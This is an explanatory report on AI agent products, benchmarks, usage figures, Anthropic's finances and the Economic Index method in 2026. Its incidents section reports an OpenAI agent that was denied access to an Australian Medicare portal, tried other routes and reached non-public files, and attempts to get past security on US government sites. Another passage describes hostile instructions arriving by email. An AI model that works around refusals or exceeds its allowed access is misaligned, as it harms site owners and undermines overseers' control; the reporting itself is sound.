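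Claude Opus 5 has the best entry on Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, with a partial score of 77.7%, but it completed only 44.3% of the tasks. Companies tend to quote the partial score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for the model of that name, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic reports 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev, which collects company-reported scores, notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading and that the model completed 41.7% of the tasks in full. Getting three-quarters of the checkpoints right has limited value for someone who needs a set of invoices reconciled, because they still have to find the errors.

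Small score differences on this benchmark are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, in which it completed 31.4% of the tasks.

Agents have still improved more since Operator than it appears from their scores. By the same rough arithmetic as for the agents of 2023, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 40% of 30-step tasks, close to CUA's score on OSWorld, but almost no 250-step tasks. To finish 44% of those, it would have to get about 99.7% of steps right, which suggests that errors per step have fallen roughly tenfold in under two years. But Snorkel AI found that the best agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, and that agents lost track of information that changed while they were working, repeated earlier work or continued with outdated plans.

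Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 and scored lower. Both times are below the human median of 1.6 hours, although that median covers the full set of tasks and presumably reflects completed work. In early 2025, people complained that it was quicker to do a task themselves than to use an agent. That is no longer true of long tasks that the agent can complete, but it may well still be true of short ones, such as checking the price of an Uber.

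### Logins, blocked sites and approvals now

ChatGPT agent could hand logins over to the user, but ChatGPT Work initially could not. When Work's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, appeared in July 2026, it worked only on public websites. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that it could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login.

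OpenAI added logins to ChatGPT's cloud browser in August. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at a supported sign-in page and shows the user a secure form. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, not to the model. Before the form appears, another model checks the request for signs of phishing. The browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so the user no longer has to start from scratch each time, as Platformer's reviewer did with Operator. The task can continue after the user closes their computer.

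Users control which websites ChatGPT can visit separately from approving its actions. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new site. Users can instead let it check each address and ask only about those that look unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under every setting, it still asks for confirmation before a booking, a payment or any other action that would be hard to reverse. With the looser settings, the agent could probably get through the earlier restaurant reservation with less help, but it would still stop before the last click.

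OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three tools for people who want the agent to use accounts they are already signed in to. One operates applications on the user's own computer, such as a spreadsheet program, another uses a browser inside the ChatGPT app, and a third works in Chrome. Using signed-in accounts brings back the risk that Operator's separate browser had reduced. OpenAI says its safeguards against prompt injection and unintended actions don't eliminate every risk, but its models seem to have become more careful. On a test of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and professional attackers will use attacks that it doesn't include.

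Of the obstacles these agents face, blocking by websites has changed least. Each site's operator still decides whether to admit automated visitors, and a site that works normally in a person's browser may block ChatGPT's. OpenAI now attaches a cryptographic signature to the cloud browser's requests so that a site can verify that they come from ChatGPT (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*). This helps operators who want to admit agents but can't tell them apart from other automated traffic, though it doesn't stop other operators from blocking agents.

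OpenAI increasingly treats clicking through a website as a fallback. It advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin when one can do the job directly. Some websites can also supply their own tools to the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT discovers these tools automatically and may return to ordinary browsing when there are none. For example, a restaurant site's tool could take the date, time and party size in a single request, so the agent would not need a screenshot for each.

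## Agents for office work and personal errands

An agent that can search files, run programs and check the results is useful well beyond programming. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), customers had begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides code. The company responded with Claude Cowork, which shares Claude Code's foundations but doesn't require programming skills. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had regarded Claude Code for some time as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool.

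Cowork users give Claude access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. Anthropic suggests asking it to sort and rename a folder of downloads, turn a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses, or draft a report from scattered notes. At first, only subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans could use Cowork, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026). Four weeks later, it ran on Windows as well as Macs and came with every paid plan.

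OpenAI expanded Codex more gradually. Fortune (2026) described the February desktop app as more intuitive than earlier versions and said it might appeal to people who aren't software engineers. According to Spicy Advisory, an April update added PDF and spreadsheet previews and more than 90 plugins for services such as Microsoft 365 and Salesforce. That spring OpenAI also released workspace agents, which ForkLog describes as shared Codex-powered assistants that a team sets up once and then uses in ChatGPT or Slack.

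In July OpenAI brought the same technology to ChatGPT, its best-known product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information from several apps, produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and can work on a project for hours. On the same day, 9to5Mac reported, the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, and the old one became ChatGPT Classic. OpenAI had therefore added chat to its coding agent's desktop app, where Codex kept a separate view for programmers.

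Work's setup was confusing. On the web and on phones, it ran in the cloud. The desktop app could also use local files, but at first it did not share conversations with the web and phone versions. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and described it as an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product. According to OpenAI (2026), cloud conversations now sync across devices, but local ones stay on the user's computer.

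The autumn's products also took on personal errands. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. It can buy cinema tickets and fill in school permission slips, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's Dots are similar. A Dot takes on a continuing responsibility and looks for things to do, whereas ChatGPT Work usually starts from a task. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

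| Launch in 2026 | Product | Where it works | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Claude Cowork | A folder on the user's computer | Subscribers paying $100 or more a month |
| Spring | Workspace agents | OpenAI's servers | Business and education customers |
| July 9 | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's servers, or the user's computer through the desktop app | Every plan on the desktop; Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans elsewhere |
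| September 8 | Muse | A separate cloud computer for each user | US adults, with a free tier |
| September 29 | Dots | A separate cloud computer for each Dot | Pro and Business Premium subscribers |

On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan worldwide. It gave no date for free accounts when asked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

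### What the companies added to the harness

These products needed few changes to the loop. Most additions affect which tools the model can call, what instructions it receives, or what starts a run.

Connections to outside services, which Anthropic calls connectors, give the model new tools, such as ones for searching a mailbox or looking up a customer. OpenAI calls them plugins, reviving a name it dropped in 2024, and its directory listed more than 10,000 by December. ChatGPT chooses a plugin based on the request unless the user names one.

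Skills are reusable instructions for a kind of job, so someone who wants reports in a particular format has to explain the format only once. Cowork came with an initial set of skills for making documents and presentations, and users can add their own standing instructions for all their work or for one folder. OpenAI packages reusable instructions with app connections in its plugins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a plan to move users to plugins from custom GPTs, an earlier feature that let people set up versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions.

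Scheduled runs start at a set time or in response to an event, without the user sending a prompt. ChatGPT can repeat a task every Monday, for example, or check a website for changes. Since August 25, Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able to set a task to start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a GitHub pull request changes. Free users can have three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day.

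The products can also run several agents or tasks at once. Cowork users can queue jobs for Claude to work through in parallel. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reported that a Dot can delegate to sub-agents. A Dot can also start a task in Codex or ChatGPT Work, for instance when it needs to analyse files on the user's computer. One request may therefore start several sessions, and a scheduled task may start a new one every day without a new request, so the number of messages people send is a poor measure of how much work agents do for them.

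### A weekly sales report

Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes one of OpenAI's examples, a "Weekly Metrics Reporter" that pulls data, makes charts, writes a summary and shares the result. A sales manager might want ChatGPT Work to do something similar every Monday at 7 a.m.

She first connects her email, a shared folder that holds the sales targets and past reports, and the company's CRM (customer relationship management system), a database of customers and deals. She then writes the instructions: count deals signed in the previous week, leave out renewals, follow the layout of the last report and email the result to the team. A run might go like this:

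1. The schedule starts the task, and the harness gives the model the instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model requests the week's signed deals from the CRM, which returns 42 records worth $196,000. It also fetches the weekly target, $200,000, and the previous report, which shows sales of $160,000.
3. The model writes a short program to check and total the records. The program finds two entries of $12,000 with the same contract number, so the model counts that deal once. Sales come to $184,000, which is 15% more than the week before and 8% below target.
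4. The model fills in the report, adds a chart and includes a note about the duplicate.
5. It opens the finished file to check that the chart matches the table.
6. It drafts an email with the report attached. Sending it requires approval, so the task pauses until the manager has looked at it.

With the agent, the manager only has to read the report and approve the email each week. If she used a chat assistant, she would have to export the records, upload them, copy the answer into the report and write the email herself.

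Reading the report carefully still takes work. The program can catch a duplicate or a wrong total, but it can't detect whether someone has entered renewals in the CRM as new deals. Every report would then overstate sales, even though the totals matched. A programmer's tests can also miss errors if they check for the wrong thing, but a sales team is less likely to have any tests at all. OpenAI sensibly advises people to start with a task they already know well, because they are more likely to spot such errors.

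OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT Work saves time is mostly testimonials. A marketing head at Zapier, a software company, used it to review thousands of leads a month and produce a weekly dashboard. She said this revealed seven figures in potential sales. OpenAI also says the agent cut its own finance team's month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. It published no measurements for either case, and the potential sales at Zapier may not become revenue.

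### What people make with Codex outside programming

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published on June 2, about five weeks before ChatGPT Work, puts knowledge workers at about 20% of Codex users. This group includes people in product management, design and research. Developers were still the largest group, but the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast. Personal users, whose projects included hobbies, study and household finances, made up a little over 5%.

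In a given week, 72% of the knowledge workers produced what OpenAI calls artifacts. These were mostly text documents (such as reports, memos and contracts) and media (images, audio and video), though PDFs and spreadsheets were growing quickly. Some 47% did engineering operations, 46% had Codex write code and 41% did research. The categories overlap, and each person counts once in a category regardless of how much they did.

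Nearly half of these users used Codex to write software, although that wasn't their profession. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University, has it write scripts that update assignments, calendars and announcements on his course website. He estimates that this saves him four to five hours a week. People like him want the code only for what it does and may never read it. That makes the agent easier to use, but they can check only the results.

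OpenAI's growth figures need more caution. The company reports that knowledge workers' use of Codex for data analysis grew by 110% week over week. At that rate, use would rise more than 1,600-fold in ten weeks, so the figure must describe a short burst or growth from a very small base. Most of this analysis was data labelling (attaching categories to records), so the growth doesn't show that office workers in general had started using Codex for spreadsheets. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the report how it decided who was a knowledge worker.

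About half of all Codex users ran more than one task at once at some point in the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. OpenAI considers this the most consequential change in its data, because it lets one person "operate at the scale of a small team". That depends on whether the person can review the output of several tasks as fast as the agents produce it, which OpenAI's report doesn't measure.

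### Acting through the user's accounts

An agent confined to one folder can do only limited damage. Anthropic warned at Cowork's launch that Claude could delete files if it misinterpreted an instruction, but the user could keep a copy elsewhere. An agent with access to email and online accounts can affect other people. Its messages come from the user's address, and recipients may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent wrote them. If a client reads a message with the wrong price, the user cannot undo the mistake by restoring an earlier version, as a programmer can with code.

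The agent may also have access to more than the task requires. ChatGPT queries a company's data with the permissions of the connected account. If the sales manager's account can open salary records, ChatGPT may be able to read them too when it runs a query for her, although they aren't needed for a sales report.

Email also makes prompt injection easier, because anyone can send an email containing hostile instructions, while a browser agent has to visit a malicious page to encounter them. If new messages trigger a task, a stranger can both start the agent and write part of what it reads. OpenAI limits the danger by pausing such tasks before any action that requires approval.

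It therefore matters which actions require the user's approval. ChatGPT's default plugin setting allows low-risk actions without asking. Dots also have built-in rules, and users can add their own to allow, forbid or require approval for an action. When a Dot looks for ways to help in the background, it has only restricted tools and can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 dots 智能助理* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. Muse asks before purchases and other sensitive steps but suggests meals or fitness ideas unprompted.

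OpenAI has also tried to keep passwords and card details away from the model. With the user's approval, a Dot can fill in a saved login from a password manager. US subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans can let it pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the card details from both the Dot and the shop. They must approve each purchase. These measures make passwords and card numbers harder to steal, but an agent that has signed in can still make mistakes, such as canceling the wrong booking.

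Personal agents are more useful when they know more about their users, which creates a privacy problem. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that some experts had privacy concerns about Muse, although Meta's executives said the information it collects would stay separate from the company's advertising systems. Engadget found that users can ask a Dot not to use something it remembers, but they can only erase its memories by deleting the whole Dot.

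### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents had gone beyond their tasks or worked around restrictions. The most politically serious was a breach on June 18 of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It happened during internal training and evaluation, not in a customer product. A model looking for Australian statistics was denied access, tried other routes and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, and that the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Punto Informatico's *Agente di OpenAI ha attaccato un sito del governo australiano*.

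OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not notify the government until September 10. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* that the message went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Other disclosures that month covered attempts to get past security measures on US government websites and the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside sites.

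These cases can't show how often a Dot or ChatGPT Work will misbehave, because customers' agents work under different safeguards. But the persistence that helps make an agent useful could also do harm when the agent has someone's logins. Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argued in The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* that monitoring systems should treat it as a warning sign when an agent tries again after a refusal.

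OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer repeated the apology before Australian lawmakers on October 6. The company promised a task force with independent Australian experts to work on managing the risks of agents and notifying governments sooner. It also offered credits and technical help for the country's cyber defences. Shortly before publishing these plans, it said it was holding back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

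## What companies disclose about users and revenue

OpenAI mostly discloses user numbers for its agents. Anthropic's most detailed figures are financial, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### Codex's weekly users

Codex had about 600,000 weekly active users (accounts that used it at least once in a week) at the start of 2026, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), a Chinese report on its growth.

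| Date in 2026 | Weekly active users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex |
| April 21 | 4 million | Codex |
| June 2 | More than 5 million | Codex |
| July 14 | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| July 21 | About 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| September 29 | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The April totals come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* and the June total from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance* cites Bloomberg for the figure of 10 million. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) covered DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company gave the latest total.

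Altman said on February 16 that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since the start of the year, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* (2026). From a base of 600,000, that means at least 1.8 million. But Tibo Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, put the February total below 1 million. Both can be right if Sottiaux meant the first days of the month, before the desktop app had much effect. OpenAI announced in June that Codex had grown more than sixfold since the app's launch, which implies a base of roughly 800,000, and Altman reported growth of 60% in the app's first week.

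The July jump followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, its move of Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and its launch of ChatGPT Work, all on July 9. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reported that the user total reached 6 million on July 12 and 7 million about a day later. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice the previous peak, and OpenAI struggled to keep up.

Agents still reach a small minority of OpenAI's users. Altman said at DevDay that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The 35 million users of Codex and ChatGPT Work equal about 3% of that number. The official ChatGPT figure in January was 800 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. By September, ChatGPT had added about 400 million weekly users, while the agents had added about 34 million. The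 two groups overlap, but these figures show no sign of people abandoning chat.

### What the user counts measure

An account counts as one weekly user whether its owner asks Codex one question or runs five agents all week. OpenAI's June announcement doesn't specify what someone has to do to count as active. Johnston and colleagues found that many Codex turns involve no tool use, so many people may use an agent much as they would a chat assistant.

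The table also mixes two counts. Only the first four rows cover Codex alone, and they show roughly eightfold growth in five months. After July 9 the total included ChatGPT Work, so the rise from 5 million in June to 35 million reflects both growth and the broader definition.

Free access and promotions also helped Codex grow. 虎嗅 lists free allowances among the reasons, alongside better models and the desktop app. When the total reached 8 million, Sottiaux reset every user's limits and kept a five-hour usage cap suspended. A free reset gives people who had used up their allowance a reason to come back that week.

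Companies also choose when to publish figures. OpenAI has tended to announce a Codex total when it passes a round number, so a decline might never appear in its announcements. The reported drop in ChatGPT agent's users became public through The Information, not OpenAI.

These counts are good evidence that many more people tried agents in 2026, since the growth is too large to come mainly from promotions. They are poor evidence of how much work people delegated, because a small group of heavy users can account for a large share of the tokens even if many others try agents out of curiosity and use very few.

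### Anthropic's revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate with free access. Anthropic's revenue has grown more than a hundredfold since 2023. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, an article on the document Anthropic filed on October 26. The figures for the two latest quarters come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The January to March row is the first half of the year minus the second quarter.

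| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | About −$1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$567 million |

Headlines about Anthropic's losses often give a number much larger than its operating result, such as $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The operating result is a better guide to whether selling Claude is profitable.

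Figures for Claude Code alone are older and second-hand. *Meet the father of Claude*, a page from the investment firm InterCapital, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its recent pace. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's total run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, and attributes the growth to business customers and Claude Code. Run rates can exaggerate, but Anthropic's actual revenue for April to June supports the May figure, since it comes to $46.4 billion when multiplied by four.

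Claude Code made up about a ninth of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025, or somewhat more if it kept growing quickly in December. This is a minimum for Anthropic's revenue from agents, because it excludes what other companies pay to run their own agents on Claude through the API.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that the prospectus contains few concrete figures about individual products. It does show that business users of Claude who don't write code generate less than $75 a month each on average. That is well above the price of a $20 subscription, but it suggests that office agents do not yet earn what coding agents can. Anthropic also states that early adoption of Cowork outpaced that of Claude Code at the same stage, though Cowork has far more potential users than a tool for programmers. In September Anthropic began merging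 Cowork with its chat application, which will make its chat and agent figures harder to separate.

Large customers have driven much of Anthropic's growth. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. Anthropic also reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*, 2026). The increase comes both from more employees using Claude and from each employee using it more, but the rate doesn't separate the two.

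Futurum warns that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes it look larger beside companies that report net. Under gross reporting, a company that sells through a reseller counts everything the customer pays, including the reseller's cut. Cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). If those partners kept a fifth of each sale (an assumption, for scale), net reporting would lower Anthropic's total by about a tenth. That would not change the trend, but it could change whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter works out at $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion in September, according to a Reuters report that Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026) relays. OpenAI's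 total includes ChatGPT subscriptions, so its revenue from agents can't be determined from that figure.

### What a chat answer and an agent task cost

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and much of the rest comes from subscriptions. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-range model of late 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those prices are a year old but still adequate for comparing the cost of a chat answer with that of an agent task.

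A chat answer costs about one cent if it uses 1,000 tokens of input, for the question and some earlier conversation, and 500 tokens of output.

Suppose an agent needs 100 passes through its loop to fix a difficult bug. The first prompt, with instructions and some of the code, is 20,000 tokens long. Each pass adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and the tools return 700. The harness sends the whole text back every time, so the model reads 20,000 tokens on the first pass, 21,000 on the second and 119,000 on the last. That adds up to 6.95 million tokens of input, although the text never exceeds 120,000.

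Providers cut the cost of this rereading with caching, which stores the model's processing of text it has already seen. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached text and 25% more than the normal price for text being cached for the first time.

| | Chat answer | Agent task, no caching | Agent task, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 6.95 million | 6.95 million |
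| Output tokens | 500 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost | $0.01 | $21.30 | $2.95 |

With caching, the agent task costs about 280 times as much as the chat answer. The ratio depends heavily on the task's length. On the same assumptions, a ten-pass task would cost about 22 cents.

Companies can earn more per customer from agents mainly because agents use more tokens. At these prices, someone who asks 20 questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month, while someone who delegates three long tasks each working day, at about $3 each, uses about $186 worth. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes Anthropic's growth to customers running more agents, which take more steps and use more tokens per task. Customers will pay $3 for a task only if the result is worth it, but an hour of a programmer's time costs far more.

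Prices per token keep falling. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra and describes it as nearly as capable. A cut of that size would bring the long task down to about 60 cents and make the chat answer cheaper by the same proportion. Customers can also pay six times the standard price for Astra's Ultrafast tier, which runs up to eight times as fast, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

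### Subscriptions and usage limits

A fixed monthly price works well for chat, because even heavy users can read only so many answers. Agents can work overnight and in parallel, so their use isn't limited in this way. At the prices above, $20 would buy about 1,900 chat answers or about seven long agent tasks. Providers can offer somewhat more than that, because list prices include their margin, but they can't offer unlimited use.

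Companies limit usage, usually over a few hours or a week, and charge more for higher limits. The $500 plan that OpenAI introduced at DevDay gives 25 times the usage of the $20 Plus plan for 25 times the price, and also includes Ultrafast. Companies can also reduce allowances. In the headline of *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), 爱范儿 praised the new products but complained that OpenAI had halved usage allowances.

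OpenAI's response to the July rush shows that limits depend closely on the supplier's costs. The company made its models run more efficiently, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity, and cut Codex's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. According to 董, the larger window had caused unexpected billing problems. The example above helps explain why, since each step there adds a charge for rereading the agent's whole history.

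Usage-based billing puts the risk on the customer instead. A company may not know how many passes a task will take. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost.

Anthropic's computing costs have grown more slowly than its revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. That total includes training models as well as running them, so serving customers cost less than 55 cents per dollar of sales. The trend partly reversed in the third quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to buy extra capacity on short contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term deals. The company gave this as the main reason for its return to an operating loss, and also cited $2 billion in charges for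 matching employees' donations.

### Why the companies moved towards agents

In March 2026, OpenAI's leaders reportedly told staff to abandon "side quests" and concentrate on coding agents and business tools. The Daily Upside, which relays the report, says the video generator Sora was among the projects cut and that OpenAI was mainly worried about Anthropic at the time. Publicly, OpenAI has put more emphasis on demand. It said in April that businesses wanted Codex faster than it could help them adopt it, and it recruited consultancies such as Accenture and PwC to assist. Both accounts can be true, though the need for consultants suggests that demand alone is not enough to get Codex adopted at large companies.

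According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic in effect put its opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value of knowledge workers' output worldwide in 2025. Nobody would pay that full amount for software that does part of the work, but the figure explains why agents appeal to sellers. Customers compare the price of a chat assistant with that of other software, while they may compare the price of an agent with the cost of having someone do the job.

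Coding agents can also speed up Anthropic's own research. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, Anthropic would have a reason to improve Claude Code even if the product earned no revenue.

Demand best explains Anthropic's growth. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, and they are unlikely to have increased their spending ninefold in a year for something that didn't work. But this revenue isn't secure, since Morningstar's analyst describes it as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, and growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. TheZvi attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's.

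Competition better explains the timing and the prices, especially at OpenAI. It had the most popular chat assistant and turned to agents in earnest only when a rival was earning billions from them. In July, hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Cheaper Chinese models add to the competition, and The Daily Upside reports that they account for roughly half of American businesses' token use.

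Anthropic released Claude Code more than a year before it first filed for a share offering, so pressure from the stock market can't have started the shift to agents, though it could well sustain it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The amount due that year is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest quarterly pace. The company has ample cash, but over time it will need customers who use far more tokens than people typing questions into a chat window.

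Forrester predicted that public investors would push Anthropic to make Claude Code cheaper to run rather than more capable. So far, Anthropic hasn't had to choose between the two. It says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and TheZvi considered the new model clearly the best available when the prospectus came out.

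## How the Economic Index separates automation from augmentation

User counts and revenue show that people are buying agents, but not how people and agents divide the work. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, studies this through conversations with Claude. Economists call it automation when a technology substitutes for human labour, and augmentation when it makes people more capable at their work. The Index applies these terms on a much smaller scale, to how one person works with Claude in one conversation.

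### From a conversation to a published total

The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), sorted a million conversations from the week of December 16 to 23, 2024. They came from the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and none came from business customers. Claude labelled the conversations inside Clio, a system Anthropic had built to find patterns in large numbers of conversations while keeping individual ones private, so the researchers did not have to read them.

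The process has four steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers yes or no to whether a conversation possibly involves an occupational task. Conversations that get a no drop out of the matching.
2. Claude matches each remaining conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The 19,530 tasks don't fit in one prompt, so Clio first arranges them under 474 headings, and those under 12 broader ones. Claude picks the best broad heading, then the best heading beneath it, then the task.
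3. With a separate prompt, Claude labels how the person worked with it, choosing from five patterns.
4. Anthropic adds up the labels and publishes totals, such as the percentage of a task's conversations that followed each pattern. A task appears only if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

For example, if someone pastes in a script that keeps crashing, Claude might choose the information technology heading, then programming and debugging, and finally the task of modifying software to correct errors.

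Clio can also work without a ready-made list like O*NET. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024) that Claude first summarises what each user wanted, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. On 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions, but Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from this kind of output.

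### The five patterns

Two of the patterns count as automation and three as augmentation. The examples are adapted from Handa and colleagues.

| Pattern | Counts as | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task with minimal interaction | Asks Claude to format technical documentation |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Goes back and forth, mainly reporting what happened | Pastes in an error, tries the fix, then pastes in the next error |
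| Task iteration | Augmentation | Goes back and forth, refining what Claude produced | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation, not a finished task | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check the person's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

If a conversation contains several patterns, Claude has to choose the most frequent one. If it isn't sure, it can answer "None", and the prompt tells it to do so "liberally".

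Six invented conversations show how the labels become a percentage.

| Conversation | Label |
|---|---|
| A café owner asks for a menu in Spanish and gets it | Directive |
| An accountant reports that a formula gives an error, tries Claude's new version and reports a different error | Feedback loop |
| A best man asks for a wedding toast, then asks for it to be shorter and less formal | Task iteration |
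| A baker asks why dough has to rise twice | Learning |
| A student asks whether there are mistakes in her own proof | Validation |
| Someone types "hi, are you there?" and leaves | None |

Two of the six conversations are automation, a share of 33%, and three are augmentation, a share of 50%. The shares add up to 83% because the remaining conversation is neither but still counts in the total.

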